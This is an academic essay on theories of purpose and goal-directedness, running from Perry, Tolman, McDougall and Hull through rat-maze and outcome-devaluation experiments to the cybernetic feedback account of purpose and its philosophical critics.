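
Here E is the present situation and H is the kitten's history, which includes its earlier acts, what followed each one and the hours since its last meal. An observer could have recorded all of H. The objection is that docility is an external relation of the kind Holt described, extended over a longer time, and "governing propensity" is just a name for it.

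Some statements of the theory can be read as defining purpose by behaviour alone. A dissertation, *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980), attributes to Tolman and Pepper the thesis that an agent acts with purpose G if and only if it persists until G and is docile with respect to G. Persisting until G means varying one's responses until G follows, so the definition mentions no inner state. Psychologists have also treated drives as shorthand for relations between observable things. In *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, Ayers (1984) explains how they might define hunger as a relation between the time since an animal last ate and its response to food.

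Perry could reply that yesterday's meal can affect the kitten today only if something inside the kitten has lasted overnight. This is true, but it doesn't rule out externalism, because Holt had already accepted "stored stimuli", and an externalist can treat them as the physical basis of a disposition.

A better reply starts from the fact that H does not show which results counted as successes. When the kitten clawed the loop, the hinge squeaked, the door opened, a draught came in and the kitten reached the fish. The notebook records all of these results in the same way. If the kitten is hungry, it claws the loop again because of the fish, but if it has just eaten and is cold, it may leave the loop alone because of the draught. Which past results affect its behaviour therefore depends on its present condition.

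The externalist can add the causes of that condition to the history. But missed meals, exercise, illness and drugs can all change how hungry the kitten is, and each will affect its squeezing, biting and clawing. Relating these four causes directly to the three kinds of act takes twelve connections, whereas placing hunger between them takes only seven, four from the causes to hunger and three from hunger to the acts. Hunger also explains why the likelihoods of the three acts change together. After a meal, for example, all three become less likely.

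This is strong evidence for a propensity, but it does not prove that having a purpose consists in having one. An externalist can still say that hunger explains the pattern of behaviour but that the purpose is the pattern itself.

A river delta makes that position harder to defend. Water spreads into several channels. Slow channels fill with silt and fast ones grow deeper, so later water follows the routes that worked best before. If a landslide blocks one channel, the water spreads out until it reaches another. The delta seems to persist and to be docile, yet it has no purpose. On Perry's theory, this is because nothing in the delta stays active through the failures, favours one outcome and selects a channel because it is expected to lead to that outcome. An externalist could exclude the delta by adding Holt's requirement of stored energy, but the source of the water's energy seems to have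 little to do with whether the delta has a purpose. Defining purpose by docility alone therefore includes too much. An externalist would need a more detailed account of what the system would do in other circumstances, and that account might amount to a full description of a propensity's outward effects.

Perry also had a counterpart to Holt's removal test. Holt asked what would happen if the object disappeared, whereas Perry asked in *Modes of Interest* what would happen if an interest disappeared. For example, a man might want wealth to gain political power. If he lost his ambition, he would stop wanting wealth, but if he stopped wanting wealth, he would still be ambitious. Wealth is therefore his means and power is his end. A miser, who wants wealth for its own sake, might have earned and saved exactly the same sums. Nobody can remove a man's ambition to test this, but someone could offer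 him high office for nothing and see whether he keeps saving. This evidence would be behavioural, even though it would show that one inner state depended on another.

### A propensity without introspection

Perry's appeal to inner propensities was compatible with his behaviourism. In "A Behavioristic View of Purpose", the 1921 paper excerpted in *The once and future behaviorism*, he also says that psychology studies the "external and internal adjustments by which the organism acts as a unit", while physiology studies the smaller processes that make them up, such as nervous impulses. A governing propensity is an internal adjustment of the whole organism, so it belongs to the psychology of behaviour and can be identified without introspection. A contemporary *Review of General Theory of Value* described Perry as "not only a realist" but "also a behaviorist".

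By the time of the Gifford lectures he had become more critical of behaviourism. In *Motor-Affective Psychology* he complains that it had ignored introspection without replacing it. But he also considered introspection unreliable, and doubted that people who rate how pleasant something is all mean the same thing by "pleasant". He thought that a mind consists in the way its parts work together, and that none of the parts needs to be mental, just as the parts of a triangle are not triangles.

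Perry's propensities can also exist when nothing is happening in consciousness or behaviour. According to *Modes of Interest*, Cain still hated Abel while asleep, because the hatred remained as a disposition, like a memory that nobody is recalling. This separates Perry from externalists who look only at what an agent has actually done, but not from those who appeal to what Cain would do when he woke up.

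Perry's view of expectation was still closer to the external position. *The Object of Interest* says that we find out what someone has in mind from their words, their gestures and the consistency of their behaviour, and that this performance is essentially what gives the thought its object. If so, behaviour is evidence of what an agent expects and also helps to give the expectation its object. On Perry's theory, then, a purpose requires an internal propensity, but what the purpose is for depends on where the activity is heading.

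Perry concluded that nobody could discover an expectation by examining the agent at a single moment. He compared looking for it in a momentary state of mind, or arrangement of nerves and muscles, to looking for New York City in a railway timetable. The comparison shows that an expectation and its object are different things, but not that a momentary state cannot reveal the object. A traveller who can read the timetable can find out which train goes to New York before it leaves the station, even though the city itself is not in the timetable.

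## Persistence and teachability as marks of purpose in animals

Perry worked out a theory of purpose without running experiments on animals. Edward Tolman, who took Perry's ethics course as a graduate student at Harvard and later spent decades running rats through mazes at Berkeley, put the theory in a form that could be tested in a laboratory. Tolman changed his view of purpose twice. In 1920 he placed it inside the animal. By 1925 he identified it with a pattern in the animal's behaviour, and from the mid-1930s he treated it as an inferred state between stimulus and response.

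### Determining adjustments

In 1920 Tolman compared a human being to a slot machine, with stimuli as the coins and responses as the sweets. An ordinary machine gives the same sweet for the same coin, but a person may cry over a book one day and laugh at it the next. Tolman therefore supposed that the human machine has internal settings, and that the current setting determines what each coin produces. These settings are his determining adjustments, or governing propensities. For example, someone who meets a strange object may handle it, smash it or push it away, depending on whether curiosity, anger or fear is active.

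Tolman inferred an adjustment wherever an animal's acts vary but stay within one class. A baby learning to walk moves its legs irregularly, but while the mood lasts, all the movements are attempts at walking. An adult's steps follow a fixed sequence. Tolman thought that anger, for example, could set off this whole sequence as if it were a single act, so the walking adjustment might fade away. It might have to take over again on rough ground.

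Tolman's most surprising example was a bird building a nest in a zoo. It bit at the air, threw sticks out of the basket that held the nest, and pulled at a twig so tangled that much of the nest came away with it. It still ended up with a neat nest. Tolman thought such behaviour could be explained mechanically. Each movement exposes the animal to some new feature of its surroundings, which sets off the next movement, and someone who knew enough about the animal and its cage could predict the entire struggle.

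Sometimes the trial acts are invisible. A man trapped in a burning hotel may rush at every exit as the kitten did, or he may stop and think. If he thinks, he imagines going through a door, which brings to mind the corridor behind it and then the stairs, and he moves when he reaches an image of the open road. Tolman defined this kind of thought as the internal presentation of stimuli that the man would encounter if he carried out the act. The man is still selecting among trial acts, but someone watching him would see only the one he chose.

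An animal can also stop trying without succeeding. The kitten might become so frightened by its own bumps and bruises that it runs off and hides when the door opens, or it might wear itself out. Tolman said it fulfils its purpose only if one of the acts that hunger prompted removes the hunger. Effort ends whether the kitten is frightened, exhausted or satisfied, which is a further reason not to define a goal as the point where activity stops. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by offering food again after a rest. The exhausted kitten should eat, and so should the frightened one once it calms down, but the satisfied one should not.

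### From inner state to pattern, and part of the way back

In "Behaviorism and Purpose" (1925), Tolman identified purpose with persistence itself and left the inner adjustment out of the definition. Anyone can observe a rat in a maze keep going through one blind alley after another until it gets to the food. Tolman contrasted his view with that of the British psychologist William McDougall, who treated the same features of behaviour as evidence from which to infer a purpose.

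*Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932) added docility, or teachability, which Tolman took from Perry. The psychologist Francis Irwin noted in a review of the book that this definition lets an experimenter demonstrate purpose even in *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism.

The definition depends on how one describes behaviour. Tolman rejected what he called the "muscle-twitchism" of John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, and described acts by what they achieve, a level he called "molar". His Berkeley colleague D. A. Macfarlane showed why this is useful. Macfarlane taught rats to swim through a flooded maze and then put in a floor, so that they had to wade. The rats still took the right turns even though their muscles now worked quite differently, so they had learned a way to the food rather than a series of strokes.

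But persistence and docility don't always show which result is the goal. Tolman held that all behaviour ultimately aims at physiological quiescence, or at escape from a disturbance. Irwin objected that eating quietens one part of the digestive tract and disturbs others, so the animal might equally be seeking a disturbance. A hungry rat persists until both effects occur, and learns whatever produces both. To tell which is the goal, an experimenter would have to produce one effect without the other.

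Tolman's own account of his next change of mind appears in the autobiography reprinted by Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*. In 1932 he had called purposes "immanent" in behaviour, by which he vaguely meant that they described the shape of the function connecting behaviour to its causes. Later he broke the function into steps. The formula R = f(E, H), which relates a response directly to the present situation and the animal's history, becomes two:

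V = g(E, H)

R = h(E, V)

V is an "intervening variable", such as the rat's demand for food. An experimenter can raise this demand by withholding food for longer, estimate it from the rat's behaviour in one apparatus, and use the estimate to predict the rat's behaviour in another.

It is hard to say whether V is a real condition of the animal or a convenient step in a calculation. Ritchie, who had worked with Tolman, attributes an external position to him in a note, which says that Tolman's purposes are dispositions and name "different ways of behaving, not different kinds of internal events or processes". But Tolman described intervening variables as hypothesised states or processes, and he denied that anyone could argue about how they relate to behaviour without implying something about what they are like. By then he had mostly returned to his view of 1920.

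### McDougall's reply

McDougall called his theory "hormic", after a Greek word for impulse. In *The Hormic Psychology*, he complained that American psychologists had begun to talk about drives without admitting that a drive is "an active striving toward a goal". He listed the facts he considered essential to such striving. An organism releases energy in a way that brings it closer to the goal. It is guided by some awareness, however vague, of its situation and of the goal. It tends to continue until it reaches the goal, and then it stops. It finds progress pleasant and failure unpleasant.

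Tolman could observe an animal's approach, persistence and stopping. McDougall held that these are signs of a striving that also has an inner side, so defining purpose by them confuses the signs of purpose with purpose itself. He thought psychologists should start from human action, where they understand striving best, and interpret simpler animals by analogy with it.

McDougall also had an argument that doesn't rely on introspection. The American psychologist Robert Woodworth had suggested that every skill comes with a tendency to use it. McDougall replied that a man may know nursery rhymes for decades without reciting them, and then start again when he has children. The capacity was there all along, so something else must determine when he uses it. McDougall attributed this to an impulse, which draws on whatever capacities serve its goal. His example is a good reason to distinguish what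 an animal can do from what it is trying to do. Experiments on rats would soon support this distinction.

McDougall's best-known illustration is weaker. In a debate with Watson, published in *Fundamentals of Psychology* (1929), he imagined Watson sticking a pin into McDougall's finger. The first time, McDougall pulls his hand away; the second time, he keeps it still and smiles. McDougall said that a behaviourist could not explain the second result unless he listened to McDougall's report of his own experience. This may be true of a behaviourist who expects one response to each stimulus, but not of Tolman, whose slot machine already had internal settings that could block a response. An experimenter could test for such a setting by offering McDougall money to move his hand, or by pricking him when he had no audience.

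McDougall made three claims: that persistence and teachability are only signs of an inner striving, that this striving always involves awareness, and that no mechanism could explain it. The first can be true even if the other two are false. Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, set out to explain striving by a mechanism, without referring to awareness.

### Hull's persisting stimulus

Hull began with a chain of habits. Hull, in *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms* (1930), supposed that an animal performs a series of acts, R₁ to R₅, the last of which is the goal act. Each act produces sensations in the muscles, and after some practice these sensations set off the next act. A chain like this needs no purpose. But hunger is present at every step, so it becomes conditioned to every act in the series. Hull guessed that the connection would be strongest for acts near the end, and he invented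 strengths to show what would happen just after R₁:

| Possible next act | Strength from the preceding act | Strength from hunger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₂ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| R₃ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| R₄ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| R₅ | 0 | 5 | 5 |

R₅ has the highest total, so the animal goes straight to it. R₂, R₃ and R₄ drop out of the series, even though repetition alone should have strengthened them.

A rat can't skip the steps that carry it across a room, but Hull was thinking of acts that serve only to prompt other acts. For example, people who can't say which finger they use to push a button through its hole often go through the motions in the air to find out. Someone who has worked out on paper that 49 × 67 is 3,283 may answer at once, without repeating the working, when asked again soon after.

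Hull defined the "purpose mechanism" as whichever stimuli stay the same throughout the series. This definition was too broad. One of his examples was a continuous strong red light, which would become conditioned to every act just as hunger does. But a rat running under a red light doesn't have the light, or anything connected with it, as a goal. Hunger by itself doesn't represent food either.

### Hull's anticipatory goal reaction

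The missing part arrived in Hull's presidential address to the American Psychological Association, which Hull (1937), in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, laid out like a geometry textbook, with eighteen definitions, six postulates and thirteen theorems. The central idea is that part of the goal reaction can occur before the animal reaches the goal. A rat can't eat without food, but it can make small chewing movements. Hull called such a part r_G, and the sensation it produces s_G. His derivation goes like this:

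1. A hungry rat runs through a series of acts that ends in food, and it eats.
2. Because hunger is present while the rat eats, hunger becomes conditioned to eating, and so to the chewing movements as well.
3. On later runs the rat is hungry from the start, so it makes the chewing movements from the start.
4. These movements produce their own sensation, which now accompanies every act in the series.
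5. Since the series ends in food, that sensation becomes conditioned to each of the acts.
6. The sensation therefore helps to set off the acts that lead to food. A fragment of eating tends to bring about the whole of it.

Now suppose the rat has learned two routes to the food and prefers the first, which an experimenter then blocks. Failure weakens the rat's tendency to take that route until its tendency to take the second is stronger, and it switches. It makes the same anticipatory chewing movements on both routes. By Hull's definition, the rat is striving, because its actions vary after frustration while such an "intent" directs them to the same reinforcing state of affairs.

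Hull's definition of a goal is internal, although he was a behaviourist with no interest in introspection. By his definition, a rat that switched routes without any anticipatory reaction would not be striving, though it would still have a purpose by Tolman's 1932 definition. Hull's definition also excludes the raindrop that the psychologist Albert Weiss used as a model of purposive behaviour, because nothing in a raindrop anticipates the sea. It would not exclude a machine. Hull wrote that a device made of inorganic materials would show the same adaptive behaviour if it obeyed his six postulates.

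Hull also derived a prediction that complicates persistence as a mark of purpose. He reasoned that when a rat's strongest response fails repeatedly, the failures weaken its other responses too, so the rat may give up while it still has a response that would have worked. He called this discouragement, and noted that nobody had yet tested the prediction. If he was right, an animal may give up on a goal that it wants and could reach.

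Tolman, McDougall and Hull all expected hungry rats to persist and to learn, so more observations of rats doing so could not help decide between their theories. That required cases in which an animal's circumstances changed and the theories led to different predictions.

### Latent learning

According to Hull's second postulate, a connection between stimulus and response grows only if a reinforcing event, such as eating, follows closely. Rats that find nothing at the end of a maze should therefore learn little about it. Tolman challenged the belief that learning requires reward, and Ritchie lists this challenge among Tolman's main contributions. Tolman credited his student Hugh Blodgett with the first crucial experiments.

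In 1929 Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end every day. A second found none for the first six days and got its food later, in the home cage. These rats improved little until they found food in the maze on the seventh day, but on the following runs their errors dropped sharply. A third group, which first found food on the third day, showed the same kind of drop.

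Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a maze of fourteen T-shaped units. One group of hungry rats always found food, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day. By the twelfth day, after a single meal in the maze, the third group was making about as few errors as the rats that had found food from the beginning. Those rats had taken more than a week to become that accurate. If the third group had started learning on the eleventh day, its errors should have fallen just as slowly. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had been learning the layout all along but had no reason to use that knowledge until there was food in the maze.

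Hull's supporters could answer that the rats in the third group had received some reward. Someone lifted them out of the maze at the end of each run and later fed them, which might have strengthened the correct turns slightly. This would explain some learning, but not the sudden improvement, unless a reward also affects how strongly an animal uses what it has already learned. Hull eventually changed his theory in that direction.

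Kenneth Spence, Hull's ally, and Ronald Lippitt tried a more direct test in a Y-shaped maze, with water at the end of one arm and food at the end of the other. During training, the rats were neither hungry nor thirsty and went down both arms equally often. The experimenters then made some hungry and others thirsty. On the first trial afterwards, the hungry rats tended to choose the arm with the food and the thirsty ones the arm with the water. But when Spence and Lippitt trained thirsty rats in a similar maze and then made them hungry, the rats did not reliably switch to the food. A strong drive during training may have kept them from learning about things they did not need at the time.

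These experimenters changed what was in the maze, or how hungry the rat was, and observed what it did next, without needing to examine the rat's internal workings. Their results count against equating what an animal has learned with what it has done so far. But they are compatible with an externalism that appeals to dispositions, since the unfed rats were disposed all along to run accurately if they found food.

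The results fit Perry's theory well. On the tenth day, the rats in Tolman and Honzik's third group were hungry and knew the maze, but had no reason to expect food at the end. One meal led them to expect it, and they began to select the right turns.

Animals' expectations can be specific. Ormrod (2008) describes an experiment by M. H. Elliott in which one group of rats ran a maze for bran mash and another for sunflower seeds, which they liked less. The bran mash group did better. When Elliott switched it to sunflower seeds on the tenth day, it did worse than the rats that had received seeds throughout. Hull cited a similar result with monkeys. If they solved a problem expecting one food and received another, they tended to refuse it, even though they would normally have eaten it. He explained their disappointment by the anticipatory reaction, because an animal prepared to eat one food is wrongly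 prepared for the other.

### Outcome devaluation

Elliott's rats ate the seeds in the maze, so the worse result might have directly made them run more slowly, just as a worse result might have made the kitten stop clawing. In 1981 the Cambridge psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ruled this out in an experiment where rats pressed a lever for food. They changed the value of the food while the rats could not press the lever.

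Experimenters taught hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. They then took the lever away and injected the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Some rats received the injections after eating the food they had worked for, and the others after eating the free food. All the rats had therefore eaten both foods and been ill, but only the first group had learned to dislike the food that pressing used to bring. Finally, the experimenters put the lever back and delivered no food.

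The rats that had come to dislike the food from the lever pressed it less. Pressing had never made them ill, and it brought them nothing during the test, so their experience with the lever gave them no reason to stop. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. A habit could not produce the difference, because it links the sight of the lever to pressing, but not pressing to the food. Psychologists now reserve the term "goal-directed" for actions that change when the value of their outcome changes, and call responses that don't "habits".

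Adams found a limit to the effect in 1982. He let some rats press a lever for food 100 times and others 500 times, then made them averse to the food. The rats with 100 presses cut back on pressing, but those with 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. Both groups would have counted as persistent and docile while they were learning, but extended practice seemed to have turned the second group's pressing from a goal-directed action into a habit.

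Tolman had suspected this about walking in 1920. It also shows why the 1932 definition is incomplete. Persistence and docility can establish that food shaped the pressing. But although food was the goal when the rat learned to press, it may no longer be the goal after 500 presses, when the rat may go on pressing for food it would refuse to eat.

It is unclear how far this transition occurs in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported it in volunteers who pressed buttons for chocolates or corn chips and then ate one of the two until they wanted no more. After two eight-minute sessions, they pressed less for the snack they were tired of, but after twelve sessions over three days, they no longer did. In 2018, however, Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training, including one with the same kind of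 snack task. A later study across several laboratories, led by Eva Pool, also found no overall effect of training length.

This may be because a few days in a laboratory is too little practice, or because people keep thinking about what they are doing when they know they are being studied. Robert Hardwick and colleagues found in 2019 that a habit can also exist without showing. Their volunteers practised pressing specific keys in response to symbols for four days, then learned a new arrangement. They had no trouble with it at their own pace, but when they had to respond within about 300 to 600 milliseconds, they often pressed the old key. The task did not involve devaluing anything, so it doesn't support the result with snacks, but it does show that a person's ability to adjust to a change is poor evidence that they have no habit.

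Even in rats, whether an act becomes a habit doesn't depend only on the amount of practice. Dickinson, Adams and a colleague found that rats became insensitive to devaluation more readily when food became available after unpredictable intervals than when it depended on the number of presses. Researchers therefore can't assume that a well-practised act has become a habit without testing it.

The devaluation test measures only behaviour, but it changes the animal and leaves the surroundings alone. Adams and Dickinson's rats all faced the same lever in the same box, and they behaved differently because of what each brought with it, including information about a particular food. This strengthens the case for an internal propensity. It doesn't show that the information takes the form of a conscious expectation, as McDougall would have it. Hull's mechanism might even produce the same result, if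 illness weakens the anticipatory chewing that used to help set off the press. An externalist can also accept the finding by including sensitivity to devaluation in the pattern of behaviour that constitutes a goal. But that pattern then depends entirely on how the animal would act if its own tastes changed, and not on the sight or position of the food.

### The same turn under different control

In 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Donald Kalish tested whether rats more easily learn to go to a place or to make a particular turn. They used a plus-shaped maze and started the rats sometimes from one end and sometimes from the opposite end. Some rats always found the food in the same place, so they had to turn left from one end and right from the other, and they learned quickly. For others, the food was always on the same side of the rat, so the same turn always led to it. Several of these rats had still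 not learned after 72 trials.

In most mazes, an animal could be heading for a particular place or repeating a learned turn. Mark Packard and James McGaugh used this ambiguity in an experiment published in 1996. During training, they started their rats from the same arm of a plus-shaped maze and put the food in the same side arm. If the start was in the south and the food in the west, a rat heading for the west arm and a rat that had simply learned to turn left would behave identically on every trial.

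On days 8 and 16, Packard and McGaugh started the rats from the opposite arm. From the north, a rat heading for the same place has to turn right, whereas a rat repeating its usual turn ends up in the east. The new start therefore completely distinguishes the two hypotheses, while a new starting cell revealed almost nothing about the courier robot's goal.

Shortly before each of these probe trials, the experimenters injected either saline, as a control, or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences nerve cells. They injected it into one of two regions. The hippocampus is important for learning about places, and the caudate nucleus, which lies deep in the front half of the brain, is important for learning habits. Most of the rats in each group behaved as follows:

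| Probe trial | Saline | Hippocampus silenced | Caudate silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 8 | Went to the usual place | Showed no clear preference | Went to the usual place |
| Day 16 | Made the usual turn | Made the usual turn | Went to the usual place |

The saline column records behaviour alone, and it is enough to show that control shifted from place to turn during the second week, although the rats' ordinary runs did not change. The day 16 caudate result required intervening in the brain. With the caudate silenced, the rats went back to heading for the place. They had not forgotten where the food was, and the system that guided them in the first week could still do so. A separate system had come to control the turn, and the probe trial on its own showed only which of the two systems was in control.

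Packard and McGaugh's experiment favours the internal position more than the others do. Someone who knew only how the saline rats ran on day 16 would have concluded that they had a habit of turning left. Packard and McGaugh found, by intervening on the brain, that each rat also had a working system for guiding it to the place where it had always found food. They still had to watch which way a rat turned to learn what the lidocaine had done. A clever behavioural test might also have revealed that system, as time pressure revealed the hidden habits of Hardwick's volunteers.

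The experiment does not establish that food was the goal of the rats in the first week but not of those in the second, because nobody had changed the value of the food and a rat might head for a place out of habit. Yutaka Kosaki, John Pearce and Anthony McGregor combined the two tests in 2018 by feeding some rats their fill of the expected food before a probe trial from the opposite arm. Hungry rats showed a slight preference for the usual place. Most of the fed rats made the usual turn instead, which suggests that going to the place depended on wanting the food but turning did not.

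## Purpose as correction by feedback

The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. In 1943, they and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth proposed an account of purpose that covers both animals and machines, such as cats and target-seeking torpedoes. On this account, the clearest kind of purposive system corrects its behaviour according to the difference between its present state and its goal. Critics have mostly asked what makes one state rather than another the goal.

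### Classifying behaviour without looking inside

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. That includes almost everything, so they divided it up in stages:

1. *Active or passive.* An object behaves actively if it supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone does not, and neither does a soaring bird.
2. *Purposeful or random.* Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition.
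3. *With or without feedback.* When a frog strikes at a fly, the strike is too fast for signals from the fly to correct it. Behaviour with feedback uses such signals along the way.
4. *Predictive or non-predictive.* An amoeba follows a source wherever it goes, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be.

Predictions also differ in order. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it has to predict only the mouse's path. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction because they have to predict the stone's path too. Rosenblueth and colleagues suspected that other mammals can manage only the lower orders.

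"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour with feedback. But it also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to exclude its own example of a frog that strikes at a fly without feedback once the movement has started. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the two statements can be reconciled if a signal from the goal has to start any purposeful act but only teleological behaviour goes on using such signals.

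### Correcting an error

In negative feedback, the error itself drives the correction. Suppose a torpedo is pointing 8 degrees to the right of a ship. At each step its steering turns it back by *k* times the error:

new error = old error − *k* × old error

| *k* | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| 2.5 | 8 | −12 | 18 | −27 |

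A minus sign means the torpedo is pointing to the left. When *k* is 0.5, it turns smoothly towards the ship. When *k* is 1.5, it overshoots by less each time until it is on course. When *k* is 2.5, every correction makes the error larger. The rule doesn't need a separate provision for currents or for a ship that changes course, because either just produces a new error.

Nahas recounts that Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients overshoot in this way when they try to pick something up. Rosenblueth knew of such a condition, called purpose tremor, which often follows an injury to the cerebellum. The patient's hand is steady at rest, but if he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues used this failure in their 1943 paper to suggest that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback.

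### Purpose as "a physiological fact"

The paper's method is external and leaves out an object's structure, and the phrase "may be interpreted" even seems to leave purpose up to the observer. Yet the paper also calls some machines "intrinsically purposeful" and the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact".

The remark about machines is the easier of the two to reconcile with the method. Rosenblueth and colleagues were contrasting the torpedo with a gun, which someone can fire for a purpose or at random. The torpedo's performance includes heading for a target, so "intrinsic" may only mean that anyone can see the purpose in that performance without asking what its makers intended. Some critics thought even this went too far. Nahas cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who objected that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out. The torpedo serves the purpose of the crew,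 who want to sink the ship.

Voluntary action is harder to fit into this account. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water doesn't choose which muscles to contract. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that "we merely trip the purpose and the reaction follows automatically". They used this to explain why physiologists could not reproduce voluntary acts by stimulating the motor areas of the brain. The current triggers the pathways to the muscles but does not trip a purpose. But if a person can trip a purpose that an electrode misses, the purpose must be a condition inside the body, which sounds much like Tolman's determining adjustment. An externalist could treat this condition, like hunger, as a mere cause of the purposive pattern, but the paper does not describe it that way.

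### The exchange with Taylor

In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed a criticism by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. Taylor pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that, by their definition of behaviour, a motionless object is "behaving" whenever the things around it move.

Taylor's more serious objection concerned final conditions. Rosenblueth and colleagues had cited the roulette wheel as a machine designed to have no purpose. According to Nahas, Taylor replied that on their definition the wheel would have a purpose once someone added a weight to it, as would a clock that happened to break down at midnight on 1 January. Both end up in a definite relation to something else, and an observer can nearly always find some such relation afterwards.

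Requiring feedback rules out the broken clock, because nothing would have corrected the clock if it had been going to break down at five past. It is less clear that feedback alone provides a goal. Taylor restated the idea without mentioning a goal, saying that an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it and oppose whatever it is doing. To call something an error, we also need to know what it deviates from. The torpedo's corrections partly show us this, because they stop when the torpedo points at the ship.

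In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted the weighted wheel as purposeful. Nahas notes that they changed their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, with the wheel and a compass needle as examples. They also insisted that a purpose must be recognisable "from the nature of the act" and not from the structure of whatever performs it. This position is consistent, but it makes the criterion for purpose very easy to meet. If a compass needle has a purpose, it is hard to see why the marble in the bowl doesn't.

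They had also complained that Taylor offered no account of his own, so he supplied one in the rejoinder. He proposed that an agent behaves purposefully when it desires a future outcome and acts in a way it believes will help bring that outcome about. The belief need not be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor added that people don't usually discover their own purposes by watching what they do.

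Taylor also noticed that Perry had reviewed a "virtually identical" thesis in 1917, using the same examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor. Perry thought neither was purposive. One might expect Wiener to have known this, since he had attended seminars by both Perry and Holt at Harvard. Taylor's concepts of belief and desire are close to Perry's concepts of expectation and governing propensity, though Perry also required the agent to have learned from results.

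If, in Taylor's broad sense of "belief", sitting down is enough to show that a man tacitly believes in his chair, then steering towards a noise might be enough to show that a torpedo tacitly believes there is a ship there. Taylor needed a further reason to attribute beliefs to the man and not to the torpedo, and behaviour alone does not provide one.

### When the goal object is missing

The philosopher Israel Scheffler developed another of Taylor's worries in 1959. Like Holt's boy at the empty pond, a cat may crouch at a mousehole with no mouse inside. The cat is after a mouse, but there is no mouse for it to reach or receive signals from.

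Perry had already met this difficulty in 1918. In a passage that Nahas quotes, he observed that someone hunting for a pin is not responding to any particular pin, and may keep hunting even if there are none around. He compared the missing pin to a key that would fit a certain lock if it existed.

An externalist can't identify the cat's goal in the same way, from the fact that it would pounce if a mouse appeared. It would also drink if a bowl of cream appeared, and it is not crouching there for cream. Scheffler himself suggested looking at how the behaviour was learned. A baby first cries because it is uncomfortable, and its mother comes. Later it may cry in order to bring her, even when she has left the house. Her earlier visits, which did take place, explain this later crying. Like docility, this account makes the goal depend on the past, but it does so without referring to expectation.

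The 1943 paper contains the beginnings of another solution, because it describes feedback in two ways. In one place, "signals from the goal" correct the behaviour. In another, the difference between the object's present state and the final state corrects it. The choice of description matters little for a torpedo homing on a noisy ship, but it matters for a thermostat. If the room is at 12°C and the dial is at 20°C, the room contains nothing at 20°C that could send a signal, but the furnace still burns because of the eight-degree difference. So feedback can work without a goal object, provided that there is something to compare the present state with, such as the thermostat's dial setting. The cat seems to need something similar, and the obvious place for it is inside the cat.

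This fits Wimsatt's claim in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* (1970) that Taylor and Scheffler were mainly attacking the black-box approach and the use of the word "teleological", and largely accepted the idea of feedback itself.

### Persistence and plasticity as a definition

Another way to cope with missing objects is to define a goal by a pattern of behaviour over many situations. The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff did this in 1950, and Ernest Nagel developed the approach further. On this definition, an outcome is a system's goal if the system shows plasticity and persistence in reaching it. The cat may fail today, but across a wide range of situations where mice are present, its movements vary so that it ends up with a mouse.

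The marble in the bowl shows that another condition is needed. Sommerhoff and Nagel required the disturbance and the response to be independent, meaning that any value of one could in principle occur with any value of the other. Perry's thermostat meets this condition because nothing in physics prevents a furnace from adding only 3 degrees when the house needs 8. A match between the heat added and the heat needed therefore requires an explanation. The marble's response is not independent of the disturbance, because its position on the side of the bowl determines how strongly gravity pulls it back.

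Slightly more complicated devices, such as Bedau's modified pendulums, can meet conditions like this one without having goals. The condition also can't be checked from a record of behaviour alone. While a thermostat is working normally, the heat from the furnace always matches the temperature, so an observer never sees the two vary independently. Someone has to disconnect the sensor to find out that they can. So the definition, which was designed to avoid the inner workings, depends on what would happen if we tampered with them.

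Nagel would not have been troubled by this. The philosophical survey *Teleology* places his analysis in the cybernetic tradition and describes him as a reductionist, who thought goal-directed systems form an important class but that we can fully describe them mechanically. A reductionist can include mechanisms in the definition, as long as the mechanisms don't themselves contain purposes.

### Representing the goal

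In *Teleology* (1976), Andrew Woodfield tried to give a single account of goals and functions in people, animals and machines. He held that a goal, in the central sense, is the object of a desire. In a wider sense, it can be the object of an internal state that resembles a desire, so simpler animals and perhaps some machines can have goals too. On this account, a cat crouches because one of its internal states represents catching a mouse and another represents crouching as a way to do it. The cat can have this goal even if there is no mouse. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl has no goal because nothing in it represents the bottom.

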